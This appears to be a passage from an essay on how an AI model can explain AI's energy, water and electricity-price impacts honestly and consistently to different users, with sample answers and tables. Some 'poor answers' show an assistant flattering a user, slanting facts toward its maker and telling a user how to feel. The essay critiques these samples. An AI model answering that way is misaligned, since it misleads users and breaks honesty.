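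People remember vivid comparisons even when they are wrong. According to the ADM+S Centre's *Australians aware of AI’s environmental costs* (2026), people in Australian focus groups tended to remember claims such as that one prompt can kill a tree, or that one sentence from a chatbot is like pouring away five litres of water. Five litres is more than 300 times Shaolei Ren's current estimate for a whole reply. The centre concludes that communication about AI's impacts should be more "visible, embodied and relatable", but the inaccurate claims people remembered were already relatable.

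An accurate comparison can be slanted too. Sam Altman compared the 0.34 Wh used by an average ChatGPT query to what an oven uses in a little over one second and what an efficient light bulb uses in a couple of minutes. Both comparisons describe the same amount of energy, but one second sounds like less than two minutes. Cao and colleagues give a similar example, in which $100 million is either 30 cents per American or the price of a private jet.

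Comparisons can differ even more when they describe different quantities, making AI's energy use look negligible or enormous. Ostrovsky writes that a 100-word message to a free chatbot uses less energy than a microwave does in 10 seconds. (For a 1,000-watt microwave, the equivalent is closer to two seconds.) Epoch AI, which published his guide, estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 gigawatts, nearly as much as New York state's peak demand of 31 gigawatts.

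Neither comparison is false, but each leaves out what the other shows. The microwave comparison covers one message, while the New York comparison covers all the world's AI, including training. The New York comparison also overstates AI's real consumption by assuming that every chip runs at full power, and it sets the whole world's AI against a single state. But it uses the state's peak demand, which lasts only briefly, and AI would look larger compared with its average demand.

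The two sides of the dispute prefer different comparisons. Masley argues in *A plug for a tool I made* that individual prompts add no meaningful amount to a person's emissions or water use. The climate writer Ketan Joshi, in *Big tech’s selective disclosure masks AI’s real climate impact*, replies that companies like figures for single queries because they distract from the total. He also objects to comparing a chatbot with an oven, since a chatbot often replaces something far more efficient, such as a calculator.

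A figure for one message is the right one for a user who wants to know what her own chats use, though Joshi is right that it can't show whether the industry's growth is a problem. The calculator is a fair comparison only for someone who would otherwise have used one. An assistant asked about AI's footprint in general should therefore give one person's use as a share of a household's and AI's total as a share of the country's.

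### Answering the abstainer

Suppose the abstainer writes that she avoids chatbots because every prompt uses a bottle of water, and asks how bad AI is for the environment. A poor answer would be:

> That's a myth. A prompt uses about five drops of water and as much electricity as nine seconds of television. You can use AI without feeling guilty.

The figures are Google's own, for a typical text prompt, but the assistant doesn't say so. It also leaves out the water that power stations use, other kinds of AI use and the industry's total, and it tells her how to feel about her choice. She could reasonably think it was defending its maker.

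The table shows a better answer, with the purpose of each part.

| Answer | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "No, a short reply uses far less than a bottle of water. Current estimates run from about 0.3 to 30 millilitres." | Gives a direct verdict, then the figure with its range |
| "The lowest counts only water used at Google's data centres. The higher ones include power stations and seem to assume more energy per reply." | Explains the system boundary and the rest of the gap |
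| "The bottle figure did appear in a major newspaper in 2024, but the researcher behind it now calls it outdated. You're right that data centres can strain the supply where water is scarce." | Explains the error and says what she has right |
| "A short reply takes about 0.3 watt-hours of electricity, and most recent estimates fall between 0.2 and 0.6. Even at the top of that range, fifty a day would be only about 0.1% of an average American household's use. A day of work with coding agents could be 7%, though that is much less certain." | Shows one person's share, for light and heavy use |
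| "AI as a whole uses a few percent of America's electricity, and data centres' power needs are roughly doubling every year. Air pollution rose near one in Memphis that ran on gas turbines." | Shows the total and a local effect |
| "Companies publish little about individual sites, and no measurements for their agents." | Says what remains unknown |
| "An AI company made me, and it profits when people use AI. For a critic's view, try Ketan Joshi. He boycotts chatbots but agrees that querying one takes less energy than heating food." | Discloses the maker's interest and offers a check |
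| "Avoiding chatbots saves you very little water or electricity. Whether you want to support the industry is a separate question, and these figures don't settle it." | Leaves the value judgement to her |

Joshi is a useful source because he concedes a point to the other side. He also describes boycotting AI as a political act that doesn't depend on saving a few grams of carbon, which may be closer to the abstainer's real reason.

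This answer is long because she asked a broad question. If she had asked only whether a prompt uses a bottle of water, the first three rows and the disclosure would be enough, as long as the engineer got the same short answer to the same question.

### Answering the engineer

The engineer writes that he works at an AI company, that AI's footprint looks trivial to him, and that he wonders whether he is missing anything. A poor answer would be:

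> The numbers support your view. A query uses about 0.3 watt-hours, roughly what an oven uses in a second. People who worry about this usually haven't looked at the data.

This treats a figure for short chats as if it covered everything and flatters him at the expense of people who disagree. The two poor answers also have the same slant, since both users hear only facts that make AI's footprint look small, so a test with paired prompts might find no difference between them.

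In the better answer below, one row stands for the passages that he and the abstainer should both get.

| Answer | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "For short chats, yes, it's tiny. But a day of work with coding agents uses thousands of times as much energy as one chat, and AI's total use is large and growing fast." | Gives a direct verdict for each kind of use |
| "You're right that one person's short chats hardly matter, and the claim that each prompt uses a bottle of water is far too high." | Says what he has right |
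| The same figures, ranges and boundaries for water and electricity, the same total, the same facts about Memphis and scarce water, the same gaps in the data and the same disclosure | Gives him everything important that the abstainer heard |
| "Google's researchers say that small groups of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy, so a typical prompt is a poor guide to the total." | Offers a source he is unlikely to dismiss as activist |
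| "Whether AI's benefits justify that growth is a question of values, and these figures don't settle it." | Leaves the value judgement to him |

The Google statement comes from the company's paper on Gemini's energy use, which Joshi quotes. The researchers gave it as their reason for reporting the median prompt rather than the average. It gives the engineer a credible source, much as Joshi does for the abstainer, because Google had little to gain by saying that some prompts use far more energy than its headline figure.

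"Trivial" has no agreed threshold, so instead of arguing about the word, the assistant gives the user the quantities and lets him decide whether it still fits.

### Answering a worried homeowner

A third user asks whether data centres have raised her electricity bill. In Heatmap Pro polls cited in Energy Analytics' *Rising Electricity Rates*, the share of Americans who blamed data centres for higher prices rose from 28% in summer 2025 to 53% by early summer 2026.

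The research is much less clear. EPRI's *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that doubling data centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by 3.5%, for a fixed level of demand. EPRI is a research institute that gets much of its money from power companies, and its estimate of the overall effect covers 2019 to 2024, before the sharpest recent increases. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), from the energy consultancy E3, cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small average increase in some counties after the first data centre arrived.

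Region seems to matter too. E3 notes that Texas and Virginia, where demand grew most, had the smallest price increases, while California and New York had the largest, although their demand fell. It adds that a 2026 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study reached similar conclusions, except in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern region, where wholesale prices jumped. Rutgers Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026) summarizes its view as "Mostly Not. Yet."

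Household rates have risen 33% since 2019, more than general inflation (Utility Dive, 2026). According to Latitude Media, earlier research by the Berkeley laboratory identified grid upgrades and extreme weather as two significant causes.

An assistant could put this to the homeowner as follows:

> Researchers don't know yet whether data centres are raising household electricity prices, and the answer probably depends on where you live. Household rates have risen by about a third since 2019, somewhat faster than prices in general, and two important reasons are grid upgrades and extreme weather. Some studies find that data centres slightly lowered prices, and others that they slightly raised them. The strongest sign of an increase comes from the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, where wholesale prices were 76% higher in early 2026 than a year before. An independent monitor attributed up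 to a quarter of that rise to data centres, but wholesale prices are only part of your bill. You have good reason to ask, because a utility can pass on the cost of power lines it builds for a data centre. Who ought to pay for those lines is a political question. The AI company that made me relies on data centres, so you may want to check your utility's latest request to raise its rates, which should explain the reasons.

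The assistant tells the user that researchers don't yet know the effect on her bill, which is the most direct answer the evidence allows. It can't honestly give a range, because studies disagree even about whether the bill goes up or down. A vague caveat might reduce her trust in the assistant, so it explains why the question is hard and gives the available figures, along with what they cover. It also tells her what she has right, discloses its maker's interest and leaves her to judge who should pay.

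The abstainer and the engineer should get the same answer if they ask this question. An assistant would misrepresent the research if it told the engineer that there is no evidence data centres raise bills, or if it told the abstainer that they have helped to push prices up by 76%.

### What must stay the same

Users who ask the same question should get the same facts, though not necessarily in the same words. The table shows which parts of an answer may differ between users and whether the advice rests on experiments or judgement.

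| Part of the answer | Between users | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on a claim | Identical | Judgement, supported by experiments on false balance in news articles |
| Figure, range and boundary | Identical | Experiments for giving a range, judgement for explaining the boundary |
| Comparisons | Identical | Experiments for using them, judgement for pairing one person's use with the total |
| What the user has right | May vary, because users make different claims | Experiments that found more goodwill but little change in beliefs |
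| How an error arose | Needed only if the user made the error | Experiments, mostly with invented stories |
| What remains unknown | Identical | Judgement, since experiments show only that vague caveats reduce trust |
| The maker's interest | Identical | Judgement, since disclosure also has costs |
| Source offered as a check | May vary, if it supports facts that everyone gets | Judgement, based mainly on one experiment about a political rumour |
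| The value question | Wording may vary, but the decision stays with the user | Judgement |

An assistant could also let users choose the comparison. Patkar and colleagues built a chatbot that showed the energy used by each reply in a unit the user had picked, such as phone charges or minutes of running a fridge. The 11 people who tried it for five days sent 56% of their prompts in its energy-saving mode. This is weak evidence that the display changed their behaviour, because the study had no comparison group and the participants came from the researchers' own networks. But if the user picks a unit in advance and the assistant uses it for everything, the assistant has less room to choose a flattering comparison each time.

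No published experiment seems to have tested complete answers like these. The closest is *Perceptions of AI and the Environment* (Abel and Kalra, 2026), a trial registered in March 2026 with no results posted. Abel and Kalra planned to show some of 1,400 Americans information about local effects, such as water shortages, and others the energy use of different AI tasks. They would then measure participants' attitudes to AI and whether they used it in a task. Because no group would see both kinds of information, the trial can't show whether seeing both leaves people better informed.
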